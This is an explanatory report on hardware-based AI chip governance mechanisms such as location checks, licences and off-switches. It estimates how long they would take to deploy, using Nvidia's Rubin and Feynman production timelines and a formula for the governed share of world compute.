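# How long AI chip governance takes to deploy: production cycles, share of world compute, and the incentive to upgrade

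## What hardware-based governance is, and why its timing matters

Hardware-based governance of AI refers to proposals for regulating artificial intelligence through the processors that train and run it. Governments already control who may buy the most powerful of these processors; the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. The proposals would go further by adding a feature, in the processor or in equipment attached to it, that reports the processor's location, measures how much computation it does, or stops it from running without permission.

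The argument for governing AI through hardware is that chips must be manufactured, shipped and installed, whereas software and data can be copied freely. Few companies can make these chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to Nvidia in design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC in fabrication, and ASML among the makers of fabrication machines. A rule binding a handful of firms would therefore cover most of the new supply. It would leave nearly all other chips unaffected, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

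The weak point of hardware-based governance is how long it takes to have an effect. A feature designed into next year's processors doesn't change last year's, which stay in use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that while such features are still in development, the number of chips without them keeps growing, and those chips are harder to govern.

### Chips, compute and the installed base

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers release chips in generations that each share one architecture. Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. To train the most capable AI systems, developers typically wire together more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

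Compute is computing power, measured in operations per second. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The installed base is all the AI chips in service at a given time, weighted by compute. Coverage is the share of the installed base that has a working governance mechanism. If there are ten old chips rated at one H100-equivalent each and five new ones rated at four each, the new chips make up a third of the total by number but two-thirds by compute. If only the new chips have a working mechanism, coverage is two-thirds. The old ones are legacy chips, sold before manufacturers included the mechanism.

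### What the mechanisms are meant to do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip or its attached hardware that reports, verifies or limits how the chip is used. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites two existing examples. The iPhone uses such a mechanism to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. For AI chips, four uses come up repeatedly.

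The simplest is the location check. Suppose an American firm sells chips to a data centre in Singapore, and officials want to confirm that the chips have not been moved to China. A server at a known address in Singapore sends the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip holds. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The check gives a maximum distance and reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. It fails if the owner can extract the key and load it onto another machine. But it is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

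An operating licence works like prepaid credit. A regulator or manufacturer issues a signed code that entitles one chip to a set amount of computation. A meter deducts the computation used, and when the balance reaches zero, the chip slows or shuts off until its owner obtains a new code. If a smuggler has the chip, the issuer stops renewing the licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe the safeguards such a code needs: the issuer's signature to prevent forgery, the chip's identity number to prevent sharing, and a serial number that only counts upward to prevent reuse. Ansari describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a commercial version of the idea, in the form of processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

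Usage metering only counts a chip's operations. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. Regulators had to trust the developers' figures. A secure meter in each chip could sign a tally of its operations, and officials could add up the tallies from a whole cluster and compare the total with the developer's figure. This works only if officials know which chips took part, because a developer could leave some out. The H100 already has counters of roughly this kind, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari rates them as the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat.

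The most ambitious use is verifying claims about training. A developer might want to show a rival government that it did not train a model on a forbidden set of biological sequence data. In proposals that Ansari summarises, the system saves snapshots of the model at intervals during training and computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of each. Inspectors later repeat selected stretches of the run from the saved records, on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match. No existing version is both provably secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

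### Where a mechanism sits

A mechanism's function is a fairly poor guide to how long it takes to deploy. A location check, for example, could be a software update or a circuit in the silicon, and the circuit would take years longer to deploy.

Governance mechanisms built into silicon are slow to deploy because no one can add a circuit to a finished chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes small security blocks made from standard circuit components. As Ansari describes the design, thousands of blocks spread across the chip each control a piece of essential logic and need periodic authorisation. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Although the blocks take up little space, they can only be introduced in a new generation of chips designed to include them.

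Governance mechanisms can also sit outside the chip, on the circuit board or in the enclosure around it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip, inside a housing that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response to it. Manufacturers could build this into new products. Technicians could also fit a version to machines already in service, for example in place of the network card, though an attacker might find an add-on easier to detach.

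Firmware, the manufacturer's low-level code that runs on the device, can reach existing chips soonest, but it has only the physical security those chips already have. The last place is the facility, which can have inspectors, cameras, seals, and verification equipment separate from the AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years of serious effort, partly by installing such narrow-purpose equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research on seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use.

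Choosing only the fast options creates a security problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that mechanisms on the AI chip itself will probably have irreparable design flaws unless governments make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of insecure chips, though it allows that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that physical inspection is ready now and software location checks are close, while on-chip metering and proof of training, which a treaty between rivals would rely on most, still need research. The case for built-in mechanisms, which have to wait for new chips, is therefore strongest where the parties trust each other least.

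### From decision to coverage

The lead time for a hardware governance mechanism is the time from the decision to require it until governed chips reach a stated coverage. The decision might be a law, an export condition or an agreement among manufacturers. Engineers then have to design the mechanism, test it against attack and fit it into the plans for a coming generation of chips. Factories then produce those chips as fast as their capacity allows. CNAS (2026) reported in May that chip supply had not kept pace with demand and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Once the first governed chips ship, their share of the installed base has to grow as data centres add new machines and retire old ones. To activate the mechanism, somebody must also run the location servers, issue the licences, keep a register of who owns which chip and, for some designs, send inspectors.

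These stages can overlap. A regulator can set up location servers while the chips are still being designed, and a manufacturer can begin design work before any law passes. Most importantly, a government can have a mechanism installed before deciding whether to use it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends that governments have the features built in early and notes that they need not use them at once. On this view, a government that is unsure whether it will ever want controls on AI training still has a reason to require the hardware now, because it can decide later whether to turn the features on but cannot add them to chips already made.

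Buyers may not see a dormant control as harmless. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. Advocates of AI chip mechanisms answer that theirs can be open to audit and reveal very little about the user. That may well persuade engineers, but it doesn't settle who can disable the chips, and an importing country could reasonably refuse them for that reason alone.

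### The 2024 estimate and its successors

*Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, puts development at 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms. Products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the necessary parts, such as checks that a device is running only approved firmware, and according to the paper, moderate effort would probably supply the missing functions. The estimate of 18 months to 4 years is for the harder task of protecting the chip against an owner who has it in hand and wants to defeat that protection. It covers only engineering, not the time needed to pass a law or replace old chips.

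Ansari credits the same authors with an estimate that, after development, it would take a further 4 years for deployment to become "sufficiently widespread", and gives a total of 6 to 8 years or more. (The figures add up to 5.5 to 8.) CNAS's own web summary includes the development range but not the 4 years. Ansari doesn't show how the 4 years were derived, and gives no growth rate for the installed base, no retirement rate, and no percentage at which deployment would count as sufficient. The 4-year estimate is best treated as a judgement made in January 2024, before much of the present building boom.

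There is also some doubt about the 18-month figure. *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes several levels of threat, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's blog post, reads the full report's timetable as allowing 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof chips. If that reading is right, the 18-month figure applies to weaker protection that is good enough where inspectors can visit.

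Later estimates differ in what they count as finished.

| Estimate | Development (years) | Spread (years) | Total (years) | What counts as finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024, with the four years that Ansari credits to its authors | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 | "Sufficiently widespread" deployment |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 | New chips saturate the stock of compute |
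| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 | Older chips no longer useful for frontier development |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, from early 2026 | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 | Tamper-proof chips replace those in major data centres |

Of these, Petrie and Aarne explain their estimate most fully. Their figure for spread comes from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of how Nvidia's chip generations have displaced one another, counted from the launch of the new generation. They call their figure for development a rough estimate. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, and they mention sources that put major architectural changes at three years. A chip can drop out of frontier work and still run for years on other jobs, so their endpoint could come well before governance hardware covers a high share of installed chips. They also note that displacement would take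 longer if growth in deployed compute slowed. Their estimate is not a fully independent check on the 2024 one, since Aarne is an author of both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an unusually low estimate of 2 to 5 years for new chips, which does not overlap with the range built on the CNAS figures. The paper calls this estimate likely but does not derive it. It gives 1 to 3 years for adding a secure processor to existing machines. The blog post's estimate is at the high end. It takes its reading of the CNAS timetable, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds 3 to 5 years for replacement. The post describes the result as feasible, not probable, and would add another year if chipmakers wait for policy before they begin.

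The estimates also start from different points. Petrie and Aarne count from the day a manufacturer begins active work, and CNAS counts years of committed effort, so neither includes the time legislators spend deciding.

Whether several years is too long depends on the deadline. Petrie and Aarne wanted a mechanism ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned enormous data-centre construction between 2025 and 2030 and AI development after 2030 may run on the same equipment. Ansari's deadline depends on leverage, because governments can impose a mechanism only while a few firms in allied countries make nearly all the advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that position erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are scenario boundaries, not forecasts. If deployment takes 5.5 to 8 years, work begun in April 2026, when Ansari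 wrote, would reach wide deployment between late 2031 and early 2034. As of April 2026, by Ansari's account, nobody had fabricated either the embedded off-switch or the guarantee-processor design, or tested one against physical attack.

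## From a required feature to the first working chips

A mechanism built into a chip can't reach customers until the chip does, and a leading AI chip takes well over two years to get from plan to delivery. Nvidia's Rubin generation is the best recent example because most of its milestones have public dates. Rubin was already in development when Nvidia announced it in June 2024 (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*). Nvidia had sent the designs to the factory by August 2025, gave customers samples in February 2026, and made its first Rubin sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

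### Specification, design and verification

Designers begin with a specification, which sets the chip's speed, power draw and functions. They describe the circuits in code, component by component, and use software to turn the description into a physical layout. They design some components themselves and license others ready-made from suppliers. Engineers verify the design throughout by simulating it, scanning the code for errors and proving mathematically that parts of the logic behave as intended.

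Specification, logic design and verification together take a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The figure comes from conversations with people who know the process. Google's TPU deployment dates provide a rough check. Google deployed its second generation 27 months after its first, and the next two at intervals of 15 months. But one team may start on a new chip before another has finished the last, so the interval between releases can be shorter than the time each design takes. A design from scratch also takes longer than a revision.

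Design ends with tape-out, when the designers send the final layout to the factory. The factory turns the layout into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of circuitry onto silicon. Adding a circuit after that requires changing the layout and making new masks.

Outsiders have to infer when Nvidia stops adding features to a chip. According to Williams in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*, the first customer samples usually indicate that the maker has frozen performance and power targets. The deadline for adding a new circuit is much earlier, because the circuit has to go through logic design and verification before tape-out. A year before Rubin's tape-out was August 2024 at the latest, when Nvidia had not yet begun production shipments of the previous generation, Blackwell. Its roadmap already listed Rubin Ultra for 2027, and by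 the tape-out it also listed Feynman for 2028. If a government waits until a chip reaches the factory to require a feature, it is too late to change that chip and may be too late to change the next one.

### From tape-out to finished servers

At TSMC, machines build the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, depositing, patterning and etching one layer after another in hundreds of steps. Technicians then cut the wafer into individual dies and test them. Packaging joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The finished packages go through more tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

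Public sources rarely say how long each step takes, but Rubin's dates give a rough total. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on 22 August 2025 that the company had taped out six new chips for the platform. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) described a plan for trial production that October, a final design by March 2026 and mass production from the second quarter. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia shipped the first samples in February 2026. Making the masks, running trial wafers, packaging them and testing the result therefore took about six months. The plan also left seven months between tape-out and the final design, which gave engineers time to correct faults that show up only in physical chips.

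Customers then had to check that the hardware worked with their own systems, while suppliers prepared to build it in quantity. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that server makers were building Rubin systems at scale, in a supply chain of more than 350 factories, and that production shipments would begin in the autumn. The main product, a rack of 72 GPUs, had shipped by the time Nvidia reported its results in November. Shilov (2026) reports that Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in its debut, so the first shipments were already in volume. Tape-out to volume shipment took 11 to 14 months.

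The last step is installation. When tracking large American data centres, Epoch AI assumes it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the building, install racks, connect the network and begin operation.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, logic design and verification | 12 months or more | IAPS, from conversations with practitioners |
| Masks, test silicon, packaging with memory, first tests | About 6 months | Rubin, August 2025 to February 2026 |
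| Customer testing, corrections, volume fabrication and packaging, server assembly | 5–8 months | Rubin, February 2026 to the quarter of first sales |
| Installation and power-up in a new building | About 5 months | Epoch AI's working assumption |

The steps add up to at least 28 to 31 months. Installing a rack in an existing hall with spare power should take less than the full 5 months.

### The Blackwell correction of 2024

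Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, for example, had a fault that engineers found late. In August 2024, when customers already had samples, Nvidia announced that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of chips that come out free of defects. Huang said that October that the chip worked, but that a design flaw, for which Nvidia was entirely to blame, had kept the yield low. The press reported a delay of three months or more. Nvidia still began shipping before the end of the year, and Epoch AI records $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

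Repairing circuits that already perform their intended function takes a few months. Adding a new function at the same stage would take longer, because engineers would have to go back to logic design and verify the whole chip again. Nvidia also had a strong incentive to fix the mask quickly, because low yield costs it money on every wafer. A weakness in a governance mechanism doesn't stop the chip from selling, so the manufacturer has little reason to delay a launch to fix it unless a regulator can block the sale.

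### Nvidia's release schedule

Since October 2023, Nvidia has published roadmaps that run two to three years ahead. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* explains that Nvidia does this because customers and server makers have to line up land, power, cooling and racks for chips that don't exist yet.

| Product | On a public roadmap since | Planned for | First shipments |
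|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | – | – | June 2020 |
| H100 (Hopper) | – | – | By October 2022 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | October 2023 | 2025 | Late 2024 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | June 2024 | 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | 2027 | – |
| Feynman | 2025 | 2028 | – |

Nvidia's new architectures have arrived a little over two years apart, or slightly less in Rubin's case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the plan as a new GPU architecture every couple of years and an update to the family every year. So far Nvidia has delivered in the years it published, or earlier.

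Rubin Ultra may break the pattern. In *Probleme beim Packaging*, Schilling reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had dropped the planned version with four compute dies because of packaging problems. The next month, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed an account by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that blamed the rack's delay on circuit-board problems. The chips could still go into the current rack design. Nvidia answered that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rack, as Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. If a mechanism depends on the rack or the circuit board, a delay to that part matters as much as a delay to the chip.

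### A requirement made in December 2026

Suppose a government decides in December 2026 that new AI chips must carry a feature in silicon, and Nvidia's engineers start work the same month. Rubin is already on sale by then. If Rubin Ultra ships in the second half of 2027 and needs the same 11 to 14 months after tape-out, its tape-out falls between May 2026 and January 2027, which leaves no time to add the feature. The chip may also have little new logic to add it to, since The Next Platform describes the original Rubin Ultra as simply a doubling of the GPU dies in each package.

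Feynman is the earliest generation with any room for a new mechanism. Nvidia gives only the year, 2028. If shipments begin in October of that year, tape-out falls between August and November 2027, which is 8 to 11 months after the decision. Design and verification take a year or longer, so a mechanism designed from scratch would narrowly miss tape-out. A small block that is already designed and verified might be included, with the first volume shipment about 22 months after the decision.

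Nvidia would probably resist even that. Feynman will have stacked GPU dies and custom memory, and Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia will make it on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, its first chip at that scale. With so much new technology to get working, Nvidia's engineers would have good reason to refuse late additions.

A mechanism that needs the full year reaches tape-out in December 2027 at the earliest, and could be in finished servers between November 2028 and February 2029 if it follows Rubin's timing. But Nvidia launches chips on a schedule, so the next opportunity after Feynman would be its yearly update, presumably in 2029, which Nvidia has not yet announced. Whether that update could include a new circuit depends on how much of the silicon changes. Blackwell's update could have included one, since Epoch AI notes that the B300's logic die differed from the B200's. If the 2029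 product reuses Feynman's dies, the mechanism has to wait for the next architecture, due around 2030 if Nvidia keeps to its two-year cycle.

The time from decision to first volume shipment is therefore about two to four years. This estimate is close to the CNAS range of 18 months to 4 years for development, although it is based on release dates rather than the difficulty of the engineering. It also assumes that Nvidia knows exactly what to build in December 2026. If a law set a goal and left the details to a regulator, the two to four years would start later.

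### How deep the change goes

The quickest option is to switch on security functions that the chips already have. Rubin racks encrypt data as it moves between chips and support attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence that nobody has altered the system. In work that predates *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie proposed that manufacturers use firmware to build an off-switch from existing security hardware, which he calls the fastest way to deploy one. This requires no changes at the factory, so Rubin chips could ship with a mechanism in 2027 if the software is ready.

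Nvidia sells these functions to protect a customer who doesn't trust the data centre that runs the machine. A governance mechanism has to work when the customer runs the data centre and wants to defeat the mechanism. Nvidia describes the system as tamper-proof, but Petrie warns that firmware-based mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure.

A separate security controller is a larger change. It could be a self-contained block within the GPU, in which case it would follow the GPU's schedule, with Feynman as the earliest candidate. It could also be a separate chip in the same package or on the circuit board. IAPS notes that modern packaging can combine dies from different manufacturing processes, so the controller could come from an older and cheaper production line. Nvidia's racks already contain a companion processor, BlueField-4, that enforces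 security policies on network traffic, and Nvidia plans its successor for 2028. An owner might disconnect a separate chip, so the GPU's own firmware or silicon would have to prevent the GPU from running without it.

Petrie's embedded security blocks go deepest into the chip, inside the compute logic. He argues that adding them would be standard procedure, because chip designers regularly use components from other firms. That is a fair description of the block, but placing it is harder because every block controls a piece of essential logic. Designers have to find places where the signals have time to spare within a clock cycle, and auditors then have to check the layout for any path through the chip that avoids the blocks. These steps add verification work in the part of the chip that Nvidia most wants to keep fast.

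Each block checks licences against a public key that the factory prints permanently into the circuit. Before tape-out, governments would also have to decide who creates and guards the matching private key, because changing the key later would require new masks. Designers could postpone that decision by writing the key into the chip after manufacture, but Petrie prefers the printed key because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

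| Change | Earliest Nvidia product | First volume shipments after a December 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on existing security functions | Rubin | 2027, if the software is ready |
| Separate security controller in the GPU | Feynman, if a proven design exists | Late 2028 |
| Security blocks inside the compute logic | Feynman's update or the next architecture | 2029–2030 |

These dates are extrapolations from Rubin's timing, and the 2027 date is the least certain, because it depends on software that nobody has scheduled.

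### What stretches the cycle

Security testing is the most likely cause of delay. Petrie wants his design to stop a clandestine project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Attackers on that budget could use lasers or voltage spikes to make the circuits skip a check, or edit the wiring with a focused beam of ions. Testers can simulate some of these attacks, but a convincing trial needs finished chips. If designers make a test chip first, it would be ready to attack about six months after tape-out, judging by Rubin's timing. A serious flaw would mean another round. Petrie also recommends that auditors take apart a sample of manufactured chips and photograph the circuits, to check that nobody has added a hidden way around the mechanism. They would have to repeat this for every new design.

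A rule that covers more than one company needs a common standard, which also takes time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 66% at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest, each on its own schedule. Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and orders them from TSMC, so a change to the logic has to pass through both companies. If the standard arrives just after a designer has closed a generation to new features, that designer needs another 15 to 27 months at the pace of past TPUs. Huawei is outside this process because it has its own manufacturing chain and no reason to follow an American rule.

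Manufacturing capacity affects the number of governed chips produced more than the date of the first one. The bottleneck has moved several times. Packaging limited production in 2023. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not logic dies, as the constraints. By May 2026, CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) listed logic wafers among the tightest constraints, with memory also short and packaging easing. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Rubin, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since the end of that year. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, so a government that wants large numbers of governed chips by 2029 depends mostly on plants that already exist or are under construction.

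A shortage doesn't necessarily favour older chips. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the older H200 to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin. If Rubin had carried a governance mechanism, the switch would have moved production from legacy chips to governed ones without a new factory. But production takes time to build up. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected Rubin shipments to keep rising through the first half of 2027, two or three quarters after the first sales.

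### From shipment to operation

The sales figures that researchers use to estimate the world's compute count chips at delivery, but Epoch AI cautions that the chips may take additional time to install and bring online. The 150 days in its data-centre timelines is a default, which it extends when satellite images or documents show that a building has no cooling or power equipment yet. So the wait can be much longer where the local grid has no spare electricity, and the chips sit in warehouses until then.

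How common this is depends on which input is scarce. CNAS found that power for data centres was the most frequent constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chips took its place in 2026. When chips are the scarcer input, buyers have buildings ready and new hardware goes into service quickly. The main constraint differs between companies, though. In late 2025 Microsoft still said energy was its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips. Epoch AI argues that lead times are growing because AI companies, which once rented modest amounts of compute, now need new data centres and more fabrication capacity to expand.

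Waiting for power can delay both governed and legacy chips. Governed chips that ship in late 2028 may not run until 2029. Owners of legacy chips bought before the deadline may also be waiting for power, and can switch the chips on long after the rule takes effect. The rule would cover those legacy chips if it applied from the date of installation rather than the date of sale, provided that inspectors could tell when an owner first turned a machine on.

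## The arithmetic of a new chip's share of world compute

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, all in legacy chips, when the first governed chips ship, and every chip sold afterwards has the governance mechanism. If total compute grows to 2.6 times its size each year and nobody retires any chips, the stock after one year is 260 units. Legacy chips make up 38% of that, so coverage, the share of compute in governed chips, is 62%. After two years the stock is 676 units and coverage is 85%.

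Coverage rises both when new chips are added and when legacy chips are retired. But adding new chips only reduces the legacy chips' share of total compute, and those chips can still be used to train a model.

### The coverage formula

Call the stock on the day of the first governed shipment K<sub>0</sub>. If it grows at a continuous rate r, then after t years total compute is

K(t) = K<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>rt</sup>

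where e is about 2.718. The rate r is the natural logarithm, written ln, of the yearly multiple. Growth of 2.6 times a year means r = ln 2.6, or about 0.96.

Owners meanwhile retire legacy compute at a rate δ. What remains after t years is

L(t) = K<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−δt</sup>

With δ = 0.05, about 5% of the remaining legacy compute goes out of service each year. Dividing L by K gives the legacy share of the total, e<sup>−(r+δ)t</sup>. All other compute in service is new. If a fraction p of new compute has the mechanism, and governed and ungoverned new chips retire at the same rate, then

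Coverage = p × (1 − e<sup>−(r+δ)t</sup>)

When p = 1, coverage reaches half after ln 2 / (r+δ) years (ln 2 ≈ 0.69) and 90% after ln 10 / (r+δ) years (ln 10 ≈ 2.3). So reaching 90% always takes about 3.3 times as long as reaching half, and reaching 99% takes twice as long as reaching 90%. With no retirement, coverage reaches half when the stock has doubled, because there is then as much new compute as old.

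K<sub>0</sub> cancels out of the division, so a late start doesn't slow the rise in coverage once it begins, but it does leave more legacy compute. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year and the first governed chips ship in two to four years, they will enter a stock 7 to 46 times as large, all of it legacy compute.

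### A fast case and a slow case

The fast case uses Li's estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that total AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The slow case uses round numbers for a world in which growth has mostly stopped. Both cases assume that every new chip has the mechanism.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total compute per year | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
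| r | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| δ | 0 | 0.05 |
| Time to 50% coverage | 9 months | 3.0 years |
| Time to 90% coverage | 2.4 years | 9.9 years |
| Time to 99% coverage | 4.8 years | 19.8 years |

The fast case is consistent with the notes to Epoch AI's sales database, according to which the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Because the fast case assumes that no chips are retired, every legacy chip is still in service when coverage reaches 90%.

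Retiring old chips speeds up coverage far more when growth is slow. If owners in the slow case never retired a chip, 90% coverage would take 12.6 years instead of 9.9. In the fast case, adding 5% retirement brings 90% coverage only about six weeks sooner.

### Spending and price-performance

The world's compute can grow because buyers spend more on chips or because each dollar buys more compute. If yearly spending grows at a continuous rate s and price-performance at a rate q, the compute sold each year grows at s + q. When growth is steady, the growth rate of the total stock, r, also equals s + q.

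Epoch AI's central estimates of sales by chip and quarter add up to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million a year later. The cost of those chips rose from about $29 billion to $51 billion. Compute sold tripled because spending grew by a factor of 1.8 and compute per dollar by a factor of 1.7. These totals leave out Amazon's first Trainium chip, for which Epoch AI has no price.

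Price-performance rose unusually fast that year because the year included most of Nvidia's switch from Hopper to Blackwell. In the table, an H100 costs $25,000 and a B200, which has 2.5 times the peak speed, costs $37,000. Compute per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 between two generations that arrived a little over two years apart, or about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI's figures for the largest AI supercomputers give a similar rate. Their performance doubled every 9 months and their cost every 13, so spending grew about 1.9 times a year and performance per dollar about 1.3 times. On those figures, spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of r.

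This makes r depend heavily on budgets. If spending stopped growing and price-performance kept improving 1.3 times a year, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too. A mechanism introduced then would take 2.6 years to reach half coverage and 8.8 years to reach 90%. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing 1.9 times a year, reaching 90% would take 3.6 years. But spending can't grow that fast for long. Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year already, and five more years of growth at 1.9 times would take it to about $25 trillion, not far below US GDP.

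### How fast compute is growing now

The growth rate of compute sold each quarter is easy to confuse with the growth rate of the total stock, which is all the compute sold so far. The two are equal only when growth has been steady for a long time. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because each quarter's sales are still large relative to the existing stock.

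In the latest estimate, from October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). The factor was roughly 6 in 2023, the year of the first rush for H100s. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The data stop in July 2026, before Nvidia's first Rubin sales.

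Epoch AI earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The different periods probably explain most of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5, since the earlier estimate includes the 2023 surge.

Li's figure for growth in the total stock, 2.6 times, covers a single year. An older Epoch AI series covers a longer period but only Nvidia chips, and shows growth of about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The table below applies the formula to each rate, assuming that the rate continues, that every new chip has the mechanism and that nobody retires any chips.

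| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Compute sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 times (2.7–4.1) | 7 months (6–8) | 1.9 years (1.6–2.3) |
| Total stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Total stock, Nvidia only | Since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10 months | 2.8 years |

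These rates are based on rough estimates. Chip companies don't consistently publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two. It is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in Amazon's. An error of the same percentage every year cancels when one year's total is divided by another's, but the growth rate will be wrong if the error changes over time, for instance if Epoch AI overestimates sales of a new chip and not those of the chip it replaced.

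### When some new chips stay outside the rule

If p is below 1, coverage can never rise above p, because ungoverned new chips keep arriving alongside governed ones even as legacy chips disappear.

How low p might be depends on which countries or companies don't adopt the rule. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If every country but China adopted the rule, and China's share of new compute stayed the same, p would be about 0.9. If the rule applied only to machines in the United States, p would be about 0.72. If only Nvidia complied, p would be near 0.66, its share of world capacity at the end of 2025. The times below assume growth by a factor of 2.6 a year and that no chips are retired.

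| Who complies | p, the ceiling on coverage | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| Everyone outside China | 0.9 | 10 months | 2.3 years |
| Owners in the United States | 0.72 | 15 months | Never |
| Nvidia only | 0.66 | 18 months | Never |

Early on, a partial rule can look much like a full one. If China stays out, coverage reaches half only about a month later than if everyone takes part, and the difference shows up as coverage nears its ceiling.

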